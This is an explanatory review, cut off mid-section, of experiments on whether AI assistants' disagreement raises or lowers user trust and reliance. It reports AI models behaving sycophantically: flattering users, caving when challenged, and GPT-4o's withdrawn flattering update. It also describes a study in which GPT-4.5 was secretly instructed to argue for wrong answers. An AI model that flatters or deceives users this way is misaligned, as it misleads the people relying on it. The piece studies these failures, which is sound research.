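# Does Pushback from AI Systems Raise or Lower User Trust? Evidence from Experiments on Knowledge Work

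## What counts as pushback and what counts as trust

Pushback is any response in which an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude disagrees with, corrects, criticises or declines to endorse what a user has said or done. When people use these assistants to write, analyse and plan at work, pushback might raise their trust by showing that the assistant is doing more than flattering them, or lower it because few people enjoy an objection. Researchers have begun to test which of these happens, mostly with people paid small sums to do short online tasks and occasionally with professionals. A separate question is whether the findings apply to people who depend emotionally on an AI system. Both "pushback" and "trust" cover several different things, so an experiment on one kind of pushback or trust can easily be mistaken for an experiment on another.

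### Five kinds of pushback

Suppose an analyst at a chain of shops forecasts that sales will grow by 8% next year and asks an AI assistant to tidy up the memo for her board. The assistant does so and adds that the forecast rests on a wrong assumption. The 8% comes from a year in which the chain opened forty shops, and the chain plans to open none next year.

Suppose a user writes a memo and an AI assistant replies that she has the number of shops wrong. The assistant is correcting a fact, and she can check it by counting the shops in the spreadsheet. If she has written that customers will accept a price rise and it replies that they probably won't, it is disagreeing with her opinion. She can't check that in the spreadsheet, and won't know who is right until next year at the earliest. If it replies that the memo's main number is hidden on page four and never explained, it is criticising her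 work. She may agree and still mind, because she wrote it.

The other two kinds of pushback depend on what she does next. She might answer that the assumption is fine and that she has made these forecasts for ten years. An assistant that holds its position will repeat the point about the forty shops and give its reasons, rather than apologise and agree that 8% is reasonable. Or she might ask whether the company should lease a bigger warehouse because of the forecast. The assistant can decline to endorse the plan and still help, for example by advising against signing and then drafting the letter to the landlord anyway.

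An experimenter can score a correction as right or wrong, but a view about price rises can't be checked against a correct answer, so the experimenter has to measure how people felt about the disagreement or whether they changed their minds. Holding a position is good only when the position is right, or at least when the user has offered nothing against it. If the analyst had replied that the board approved thirty new shops last week, the assistant should have given way.

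Anthropic, which makes Claude, draws fairly similar distinctions when it grades its own models. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to assess about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives, including their careers. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude's replies failed on these criteria in 18% of the conversations where the user argued with it and in 9% of those where the user did not. The study did not assign users to argue, and they argued most about relationships, where Claude was unusually agreeable anyway, so the arguing may not explain the whole gap. Still, assistants that object once and then give in at the first complaint are common enough to need their own category.

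The classifier was meant to detect sycophancy, which is agreeing with, flattering or affirming a user when the facts or her interests do not warrant it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines it as excessive or uncritical alignment with what the user asserts, and distinguishes assertions about information, judgements and feelings. Du and colleagues point out that a sycophantic reply need not contain anything false. An assistant could truthfully tell the analyst that her memo reads beautifully and not mention the forty shops. They also observe that sycophancy in language models mostly occurs after the user has revealed what she thinks. An experimenter comparing agreement with pushback therefore has to get participants to state their views first.

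### Why developers watch approval

Users' dislike of pushback can affect more than their own conversations, because ratings feed into training. The last stages of training a language model include reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one of those signals, an analyst who gives the forty-shops reply a thumbs-down pushes training slightly towards an assistant that keeps quiet. Enough of these ratings could eliminate pushback, even if every correction was right.

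Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the new version was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions, and on Monday it began restoring the old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour the more agreeable reply.

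Before launching the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users to compare how they responded to different versions. The users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

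All this is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresh data, and OpenAI reported no test that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The evidence does seem solid that people in a short trial approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both ask their models for pushback in their published guidance. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists honesty, objectivity and avoiding sycophancy among the default behaviours it wants, but concedes that its models do not yet fully meet this standard. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and to voice its concerns when it disagrees with a request and then respect the user's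 wishes.

### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

Trust is an attitude, which *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) describes as the user's belief that the AI will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is what the user does, such as whether the analyst changes her 8% forecast. She may have little trust in the assistant but accept its correction because she is short of time before the nine o'clock board meeting, or she may trust it and still keep her forecast.

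In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system at the right moments. One reason is that a user can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her.

Trust ratings go with both good and bad decisions, so a researcher who has only the rating can't tell which kind a user made. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited medical doctors through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and gave each of them 30 invented patients. For each patient, the doctor made a diagnosis alone, saw the assistant's diagnosis, decided again, learned the right answer and then rated her trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. A program, not a language model, produced the assistant's diagnoses at this stage. It gave right and wrong ones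 at set rates and was right about 71% of the time. The doctors accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of the correct ones when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise.

The doctors were rating performance trust, the belief that a system is capable and reliable. Srinivasan and Thomason mention moral trust, the belief that a system is honest and has integrity, but set it aside. That omission matters for research on pushback. If the assistant was wrong about the shops, and the forty openings happened a year earlier, the analyst would have a reason to think less of its competence and perhaps a reason to think better of its honesty, since a flatterer would have said nothing. If she is asked only how much she trusts the assistant, the two effects may cancel out in her answer.

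Longer questionnaires do not necessarily help. The Trust in Automation scale, a standard instrument in this field, covers the system's competence and predictability, but also users' familiarity with such systems, their general readiness to trust and their view of the developers' intentions. The average score could stay flat while these components moved in opposite directions.

Satisfaction is a separate matter of whether the analyst enjoyed the exchange and would like more of the same. A thumbs-up probably measures satisfaction better than it measures anything else. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use the product. None of these measures whether users believe what the model tells them, or whether they should. The analyst could find the forty-shops reply irritating but still believe it and correct her forecast,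 and the company's data would show only a thumbs-down.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance and under-reliance are measured separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that users follow, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that they reject.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. It can be measured as the share of answers the user expects to be right divided by the share that are right. The closer this ratio is to 1, the better, and it has to be close to 1 for each type of task separately. Suppose a system gets 95% of arithmetic questions and 45% of forecasts right, and a user expects it to get 70% right on both. Over an equal mix of the two, her ratio is exactly 1, but she trusts the system too little on arithmetic (0.74) and far too much on forecasts (1.56).

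An invented example shows why the two reliance figures should be read together. An assistant advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 70 right. One group of users has an agreeable version, and another has a version that questions them before they decide.

| | Agreeable assistant | Questioning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 70) | 65 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 30) | 24 | 12 |
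| Over-reliance | 80% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 7% | 14% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 71 | 78 |

Because the decisions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Users of the agreeable assistant therefore get 65 decisions right by following it and 6 by rejecting it, for a total of 71, one more than if they had accepted everything unread. Users of the questioning assistant get 60 right by following it and 18 by rejecting it, for a total of 78. They also reject more good advice than the first group and find the process more tiresome, so they could well rate the assistant lower on trust despite making seven more correct decisions.

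The advantage depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the assistant's accuracy rises from 70% to 95% while the rates of over- and under-reliance stay the same, the agreeable version does better, with about 89 correct decisions compared with 84 for the questioning version. The two versions break even at an accuracy of roughly 85%. Because questioning can help people when the assistant is mediocre but hurt them when it is good, an experiment has to report the assistant's accuracy.

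Studies also differ in which cases they count. Srinivasan and Thomason exclude every case in which the user's first answer already matched the assistant's. The argument for this is that the advice misled nobody if the user and the assistant made the same mistake independently. Suppose that users of the agreeable assistant had already made the same mistake in 12 of the 30 bad cases, and stuck to it. Excluding those cases leaves 12 wrong recommendations followed out of 18, so over-reliance is 67% rather than 80%, even though users behaved the same way. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take the broader view of reliance, ten look at whether users switch or stand firm when the advice contradicts them, and two use a third scheme. Readers comparing percentages across experiments first need to check which cases each one counts.

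### Random assignment and who takes part

Even careful counting can't show that pushback caused a difference if people choose their own assistant. If the analyst's company let its staff choose between the two assistants, the people who picked the questioning one might already be more careful, and they might have made better decisions with either. Random assignment addresses this problem. The experimenter gives each participant one of the assistants at random, so that on average the groups are alike in care, confidence and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If one group then does better by more than chance would produce, the assistant is the likely reason.

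Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned each doctor a sequence of cases, but they could not assign a level of trust, so the link between the doctors' trust and their mistakes may not be causal. Doctors who felt unsure of themselves may have both trusted the assistant more and accepted more of its errors.

Even when users are randomly assigned to one of two assistants, the experiment only shows the combined effect of everything that differs between the assistants, which may include more than pushback. An assistant instructed to challenge its users might also write longer replies in a less warm tone, and the tone could be what lowers trust. Few experiments vary pushback while holding everything else constant.

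Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowdworkers, who do short tasks for pay through an online platform. In 45% of the studies, the task was not relevant to what the participants knew about. Recruiting such participants is reasonable because experimenters need large samples to detect small effects, and the average study had about 309 participants. Some crowdworkers may also be knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of analysis, writing, design or judgment, but the platform tasks are not part of those jobs.

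If a crowdworker is shown the analyst's memo and the same objection about the forty shops, she can accept the correction in a minute without hurting her pride, because she did not write the memo, has never heard of the chain and will not have to face its board. The analyst has spent weeks on the forecast, has information about the business that the assistant lacks, is responsible for the number if it is wrong, and will be using the same assistant tomorrow.

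The direction of this bias is unclear. A crowdworker might take a correction more gracefully than the analyst would, or she might accept anything that lets her finish and get paid. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is clearly worth the effort, as with an email to one's boss compared with judging the mood of a tweet. This suggests that crowdwork experiments overstate over-reliance, but it doesn't show how people take criticism of something they made themselves.

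Recruiting professionals fixes part of the problem. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment had real expertise, and the researchers excluded anyone whose unaided diagnoses were close to guesswork, in case they had lied about their qualifications. But the doctors were diagnosing synthetic patients for $2 plus ten cents for each correct final answer, so a misdiagnosis cost them ten cents. Qualified people were also scarce on the platform, so the researchers settled for 20 doctors per condition, compared with 30 lay people per condition in a parallel experiment with school science questions.

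## Why disagreement can raise trust or lower it

When an assistant tells the analyst that her 8% forecast is wrong, she learns something about the assistant as well as the forecast. She might decide that it doesn't understand retail. She might decide that it is honest, because a flatterer would have praised the memo, or that it is trying to save her from a bad board meeting. Or she might feel hurt and decide that a chatbot shouldn't be judging her work. Each reaction has a different mechanism, and the same objection can raise or lower her trust depending on which mechanism is strongest.

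### Agreement as a sign of competence

People who can't check an assistant's answers can still compare them with their own. If an analyst feels sure of ten facts about her company and the assistant agrees with her on nine, she has some reason to believe it about an eleventh that she doesn't know. Likewise, an assistant that keeps contradicting her on things she feels sure of is probably bad at the job, and she can conclude this without her pride being hurt. Both inferences require that she is usually right when she feels sure and that the assistant reached its answers independently of hers.

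Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, took this idea from psychological research on human advisers and tested it on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform. They asked 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each of 30 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then made a final choice. The model's predictions were actually yes-or-no answers that the researchers had fixed in advance, and they came without explanations or conversation.

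For the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin chose ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that matched this popular answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases. All three models were right 70% of the time, because each contradicted as many correct popular answers as incorrect ones. In the last ten cases, which people found harder to judge, every participant saw the same predictions.

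Participants who had seen the model agree with them every time relied on it more in the last ten cases than those who had seen it agree 40% of the time. They switched from their own answer to the model's more often, by about half a standard deviation, and rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable. They also relied on it more when its predictions were wrong, so agreement had raised their trust without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones.

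The effect largely disappeared once people learned how accurate the model was. In a second experiment with 466 new participants, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. After that, the model's accuracy affected how much people relied on it, while its agreement with them had no overall effect. Trust and reliance also diverged among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate. Those with the more agreeable version rated it as more competent but followed it no more often, and possibly a little less. Lu and Yin suggest that people start to doubt themselves when they learn that a model was right when it disagreed with them.

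In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, however, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) found that how often advice agreed with people made little difference to how much they relied on it later. Their 493 crowdworkers predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The researchers switched between two real statistical models so that the advice matched each participant's own answer on one, five or nine of ten hard cases.

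This is weaker evidence against the mechanism than it looks. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so they were mostly guessing, and the model's agreement with their guesses was no sign of its competence. Fogliato and colleagues had also told everyone that the model's probabilities were well calibrated, so participants had less need to judge it in other ways. The participants were split across 18 conditions, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. It did find that, when participants received no feedback, agreement made them more confident in their own predictions. Agreement may therefore raise users' opinion of themselves as much as their opinion of the system.

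People can also read too much into agreement between parts of an AI system's own advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), researchers split the advice into parts that came from different kinds of input. Participants followed the advice more when the parts agreed, although it was right 75% of the time either way.

### Disagreement as a sign of independence

Users value agreement less if they suspect that the assistant copied their opinion. Someone who has heard that chatbots flatter people might find "8% looks reasonable" worthless and take notice only when the assistant objects. The objection then raises her trust because she thinks an assistant designed only to please her would not have made it. This works only if she already suspects flattery and doesn't expect a flattering assistant to object sometimes to look independent.

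Few studies test this directly. The closest is *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which 121 people from Prolific answered a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. If a participant valued caring for friends above achievement, one adviser told her to go because being there shows she cares, and another told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home because she would be a better friend if she didn't overextend herself.

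Participants said they would most like to ask the adviser that shared their values but opposed the choice those values favoured. They picked it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that agreed with them on both values and choice, and 29% for the one that agreed only on the choice. So people do not always want an adviser to endorse what they are inclined to do, even when they could pick one that does.

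Participants may have wanted to hear the other side, so the result doesn't show that they suspected the other two advisers of flattery. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose but didn't ask them to rate their trust. They also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some of the "opposing" advice may have matched what the person would have done anyway. The preference faded when participants had to pick an adviser for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf. When they could choose to use no adviser, they did so in 12% of cases where they would only be consulting one and in 38% where it would act for them.

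### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how one of two equally reasonable users could lose trust after a disagreement while the other gains it. For each kind of assistant the user might be dealing with, the rule multiplies the user's prior probability of that kind by the chance that it would have behaved as the assistant did. Dividing the result for one kind by the total for all kinds gives the updated probability of that kind. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

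Suppose a user has an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. A good assistant is right 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and both reach their answers independently of hers. A sycophantic assistant always agrees with her.

The user and a good assistant agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so they disagree with probability 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. With a poor assistant, the probability of disagreement is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.50. With a sycophant, it is zero.

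If the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good or poor, and it disagrees with her, the probability that it is good becomes:

(0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.13 / 0.38 ≈ 34%

If it agrees, the probability is 0.37 / 0.62, or about 60%. The same steps give the other rows.

| What the user thinks the assistant may be, each equally likely | Chance it is good, beforehand | After it disagrees | After it agrees |
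|---|---|---|---|
| Good or poor | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Good or sycophantic | 50% | 100% | 43% |
| Good, poor or sycophantic | 33% | 34% | 33% |

Disagreement should lower a user's trust in the assistant if she worries that it is incompetent, and raise it if she worries that it flatters her. If she worries equally about both, she learns almost nothing about how far to trust it, because the disagreement rules out a flattering assistant but also makes an incompetent one more likely relative to a competent one. An experimenter who doesn't know what participants suspected beforehand therefore can't predict whether disagreement will raise or lower trust, and may average over people whose trust moved in opposite directions.

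The user's suspicions also determine whether she should change her answer. When a good assistant disagrees with her, the chance that she is right falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%. In the second row, she knows after the disagreement that the assistant is good, so she should switch. In the first row, the assistant may well be a poor one, so she still has a 63% chance of being right and should keep her answer.

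Unlike this one, real sycophants sometimes disagree. If the sycophant disagrees 5% of the time, disagreement raises the probability of "good" in the second row to 84% instead of 100%. Disagreement can also lower that probability if somebody may have instructed the assistant to object to everything, as can happen when an experimenter assigns an AI system to dissent in a group. If a good assistant and an automatic objector are equally likely beforehand, disagreement lowers the probability of "good" to 21%.

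The weakest assumption is that the user knows how often she is right. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that people's confidence in their own judgement is a poor guide to their accuracy. Suppose the user is right only 50% of the time but still believes she is right 80% of the time. A good assistant will then disagree with her on half the questions, which is the rate she would expect from a poor one. She will conclude that the assistant is poor, and she will become surer of this as she asks more questions.

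### Judging the motive

Besides counting agreements and disagreements, a user may consider why the assistant objected. She may forgive or even admire an objection meant to protect her or someone else.

Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, studied how a robot's refusal affects trust, using a written story about two warehouse robots. They define constructive disobedience as refusing an order because it conflicts with a higher rule or with what the person giving it really wants. In the story, a remote worker tests both robots with the same commands. They behave identically until the worker tells them to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One says "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other apologises, explains that this would violate safety regulations, and leaves the pallet where it is.

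The participants were 60 unpaid volunteers from two US Navy centres, 55 of whom passed enough attention checks to be included in the analysis. Each read about both robots and rated them. The researchers varied which name went with which behaviour and which robot people rated first. The study used no language model, and nobody interacted with a real robot.

People trusted the robot that refused more than the obedient robot on every overall measure. On scales from 0 to 5, they rated it 4.27 against 3.62 for performance trust and 4.26 against 3.46 for moral trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their willingness to rely on it at 4.38, against 2.86 for the obedient robot. Its advantage was large on questions about competence and ethics but tiny on questions about reliability, and people rated it slightly less predictable than the obedient robot.

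But participants had good reason to approve of this refusal. The robot was right about the exit and explained its reason in one sentence, and the comparison with the obedient robot made the danger hard to miss. Participants were also reading about an order that somebody else had given. Briggs and Wasylyshyn did not test a robot that refuses when there is no hazard, and they warn that such mistakes could reduce trust more than good refusals raise it. They also cite earlier work by Malle and Phillips in which people's trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched their own moral view. If that happened here, the robot gained trust because participants agreed with its decision to disobey the worker.

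People find it harder to judge motives when nobody states them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students discuss science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for assigned answers. In one experiment, 123 students were told the correct answer after each conversation. Those who had heard the model argue for the wrong answer four times in a row noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9). If people can't recognise deliberate deception even after being told the correct answers, they may also fail to recognise good intentions in an assistant that corrects them.

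### Threats to self-image

An objection can also make the user feel worse about herself. If the assistant is right about the forty shops, the analyst has made a basic error in the work she is paid for, and it hurts less to decide that the assistant is stupid. This mechanism predicts that she will trust the assistant less than the evidence warrants, especially when it criticises something she made.

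Lu and Yin cite research that offers some support, although it studied human advisers rather than AI. "Naive realism" is people's tendency to believe that they see the world objectively and that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed or biased. People with this belief often discount or ignore advisers who disagree with them. Naive realism is close to a threatened self-image, but a person can hold the belief without feeling threatened.

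Wounded pride and a sensible judgement about the assistant's competence both lower trust after a disagreement, so they are hard to separate. An experiment could have the assistant criticise either an analyst's own memo or a colleague's memo in which she is equally confident. If she is only judging competence, her trust should fall by the same amount in both cases, but if her pride is hurt, it should fall further when the memo is hers. An experiment could also show users that the assistant was right. Those who had doubted its competence would then think better of it, but those whose pride was hurt might resent it even more.

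Participants in Lu and Yin's study and in Briggs and Wasylyshyn's had little pride at stake. The first study asked them to guess whether a stranger wanted a second date, which isn't part of anyone's job, and the second used a warehouse order that was someone else's. The mechanism should be weaker when users care little about the task or have asked for criticism of a rough draft, and strongest when a professional has already sent the memo to her boss. The assistant's tone may also matter.

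### Experts, checkable tasks and repeated use

An expert has more reason than a beginner to treat disagreement as a sign of incompetence. In the worked example, if the user is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, one disagreement lowers the probability that the assistant is good rather than poor from 50% to 22%. If the user is guessing, the probability stays at 50%. A good assistant should disagree with this expert on only 14% of questions but with a beginner who is right 60% of the time on 42%, so unbroken agreement should make the beginner suspect flattery sooner. Experts should also be better at telling sound objections from unfounded ones, and they have more professional pride to protect.

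Lu and Yin's third experiment suggests that the effect of disagreement depends on people's confidence, though it doesn't show whether expertise matters. They recruited 402 crowdworkers and analysed 308 of them, to keep the level of agreement similar across groups. When the model contradicted people on cases they felt sure about, their reliance on it fell only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where it agreed with them. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough by such contradictions, and they caution against applying their results to experts.

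If users can check the answer, they should no longer need to judge the assistant's competence by whether it agreed with them. In the worked example, the probability that the assistant is good rather than poor rises to 64% when the user learns it was right and falls to 17% when she learns it was wrong, whatever she had said. A correction that proves right should also reassure a user who suspected flattery, and show her that the objection had a sound basis. Her pride may still suffer, because she can no longer tell herself that the assistant made the mistake.

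Jones and colleagues showed how much checking matters in an experiment with 420 students. About half talked to the model, while the rest saw only a one-line hint. In the last of five conversations, the model argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% gave up their answer if the model had been right all four times before, and 21% did if it had been wrong all four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model had agreed with every student in exactly two of the first four conversations, so students without feedback could not judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them.

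Repeated use should strengthen whatever the user suspected at the start. After the assistant in the worked example agrees with her ten times in a row, she should be 98% sure that it is good if the only alternative she considers is a poor assistant, but only 5% sure if the only alternative is a sycophantic one. Over time, a user who considers the assistant's motives would come to value one whose objections proved justified and ignore one that raised false alarms. A user whose pride is hurt by every objection might stop showing the assistant her drafts.

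Long use does not replace feedback, however. When Jones and colleagues told students the right answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. When the researchers withheld the answers, they saw no systematic change from one conversation to the next. Students relied heavily on the adviser at first and cut back only when they had evidence of its mistakes. Suspicion of flattery doesn't seem to have protected them either, since flattering the student was more closely associated with successful persuasion than any other strategy the researchers identified. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, though, so it may not have caused the success.

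## Disagreement with opinions and drafts

Whether a four-day working week should become standard is a matter of opinion, so people who discuss it with an assistant can judge the assistant only by how it argues and how it treats them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people to discuss this and two other policies with a chatbot that either challenged or flattered them. Another 198 people used the same chatbot to revise emails they had just written.

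### Four versions of one chatbot

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Naveed and Fain made four versions of it by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, which the user doesn't see. They told the "objective" version to correct the user directly, point out flawed assumptions without being asked, and hold its position unless she gave it a genuine reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user's view first, raise any concerns gently, and move towards her view if she objected. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree with her even when it had information that contradicted her. The baseline version had no such instructions.

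If the analyst from the earlier example asked about her 8% forecast, the objective version should bring up the forty shops straight away. The soft version might praise the forecast and then tentatively mention the shops, and the hard version would look for reasons 8% is right.

Before recruiting anyone, Naveed and Fain checked the four versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models.

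| How often the model... | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| accepted the user's framing of a problem | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| sided with both parties to the same conflict, when each told their side | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| ended with the right answer after a user argued for a wrong one | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| answered correctly when the user gave no opinion | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

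All four versions did equally well when the user gave no opinion, so the instructions had not changed the model's knowledge. The versions differed widely when the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and a simulated user then argued repeatedly for a different answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the baseline.

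An assistant that never changed its answers would also do well on this test, because the simulated user was arguing for wrong ones. The score therefore doesn't show whether the objective version would change its answer for someone with a good point, such as the analyst with news of thirty more shops.

### Lower ratings, similar influence

Naveed and Fain recruited the 200 participants in the opinion study from the United States through Prolific. Participants were 39 years old on average, 46% worked full time, and half used chatbots every day. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each participant to one version and paid them $6.67 for about 20 minutes. Besides the four-day week, participants discussed a ban on single-use plastics and stronger content moderation on social media. They stated their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion, which lasted 3.4 exchanges on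 average.

After each discussion, participants also rated the chatbot on five-point scales. Those who had the objective version gave it 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for the topic and for people's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it, the gap was 0.52 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78). The objective version also scored 0.64 points lower than the baseline on satisfaction and 0.78 lower on respect for the participant's viewpoint. On both measures, it scored clearly below the two sycophantic versions too.

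Even so, 3.73 is above the scale's midpoint, so participants generally trusted the objective version, though less than they trusted the default. The trust measure was also a single statement, "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM", which mostly measures performance trust. If the objections made some participants think the chatbot was more honest, their ratings could easily have failed to show it.

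Despite its lower ratings, the objective version changed participants' opinion ratings about as often as the baseline did, in 36% of discussions compared with 38%, a difference well within chance. Compared with the baseline, it moved people's ratings about a third of a point towards opposing the policies. Naveed and Fain point out that this does not necessarily mean people moved away from their original view, and no answer is correct on such topics.

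Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. This might be a benefit, since a good objection should sometimes make people less sure. But confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic version, which had instructions never to challenge the user. The difference across all four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested (p = 0.056). Average confidence rose slightly during the discussions, by an amount that did not differ detectably between versions.

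Naveed and Fain call the contrast between the benchmarks and the ratings an "accuracy-approval gap", but they measured accuracy with a simulated user and approval with real people who were discussing something else. They acknowledge that nobody chose a flattering chatbot over an accurate one, because no participant saw the objective version get more answers right. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison, because its participants solved problems with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. The gap still matters to a developer that trains models on user ratings, since those ratings would penalize the version that best withstood pressure.

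### Why extra flattery earned no extra trust

Participants did not rate either sycophantic version of the chatbot detectably higher than the baseline on trust, satisfaction or respect, though one might expect a chatbot that never disagrees to earn more trust if disagreement lowers it.

Naveed and Fain suggest that more flattery made little difference because the baseline model was already so sycophantic. On three sets of questions about philosophy, politics and language research, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They also had it comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark that the user really liked the piece. When the comments differed in warmth, those that followed the remark were more positive in 95% of cases. The figures were 92% and 90% for the soft and hard versions, which were instructed to flatter,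 so the baseline model's feedback was at least as flattering as theirs.

Participants may also have had little chance to notice the biggest difference between the versions, which was how easily the chatbot gave way in an argument. If a participant says that plastics should be banned and the chatbot calls this a thoughtful position, the participant has nothing to argue with. After three or four exchanges, a chatbot that would have given way immediately may look much the same as one that would have defended its position for a while.

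The rating scale could have hidden a difference, because the baseline averaged 4.26 out of 5 and left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Some participants may have liked the extra flattery while others became suspicious of it, as in the worked example with Bayes' rule, and the average would then barely change.

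### Disagreement or tone?

Participants may have trusted the objective version less because it disagreed with them, or because of how it talked. Besides disagreement, its instructions required it to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief, avoid softening corrections so much that they became unclear, and admit uncertainty with phrases such as "I am not certain, but...". Any of these could lower trust by itself. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of doubt lowered users' trust and made them agree less with its answers.

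Suppose the analyst gets the reply "The 8% is wrong. It comes from a year with forty openings." A friendlier assistant might make the same correction by writing that the memo is clear and well organised, that the board will probably ask about the forty openings, and that the 8% depends on them. If she trusts the blunt reply less, the tone is the cause, and the developer could change it without removing the correction. If she trusts both replies equally little, the disagreement itself lowers her trust, and a friendlier tone won't help.

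Naveed and Fain tested no such pair and say they can't separate the two explanations. The large gap on respect may reflect tone, particularly since the objective version had instructions to be respectful, but it may also reflect the disagreement itself, because people can feel disrespected even when someone disagrees politely.

Separating tone from disagreement takes more than rewriting one line of a prompt, because the two are linked inside the models. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained several models to sound warmer, then asked them factual questions that included a user's false belief. The warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' because they were more likely to agree with the user. Naveed and Fain changed only the prompt, but the same link could affect both methods. Experimenters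 who ask for a friendly assistant that disagrees should therefore read the transcripts to check that it still does.

### Compliments and steadiness

Varying manner and agreement independently is a better way to separate their effects. Sun and Wang (2025) did this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, which they presented in April 2026 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. They asked 224 Americans recruited through Prolific to discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They chose the topic because a pilot group had split almost evenly on it, with 45% in favour and 40% against. Participants spent about six minutes on the whole session and received $1.50.

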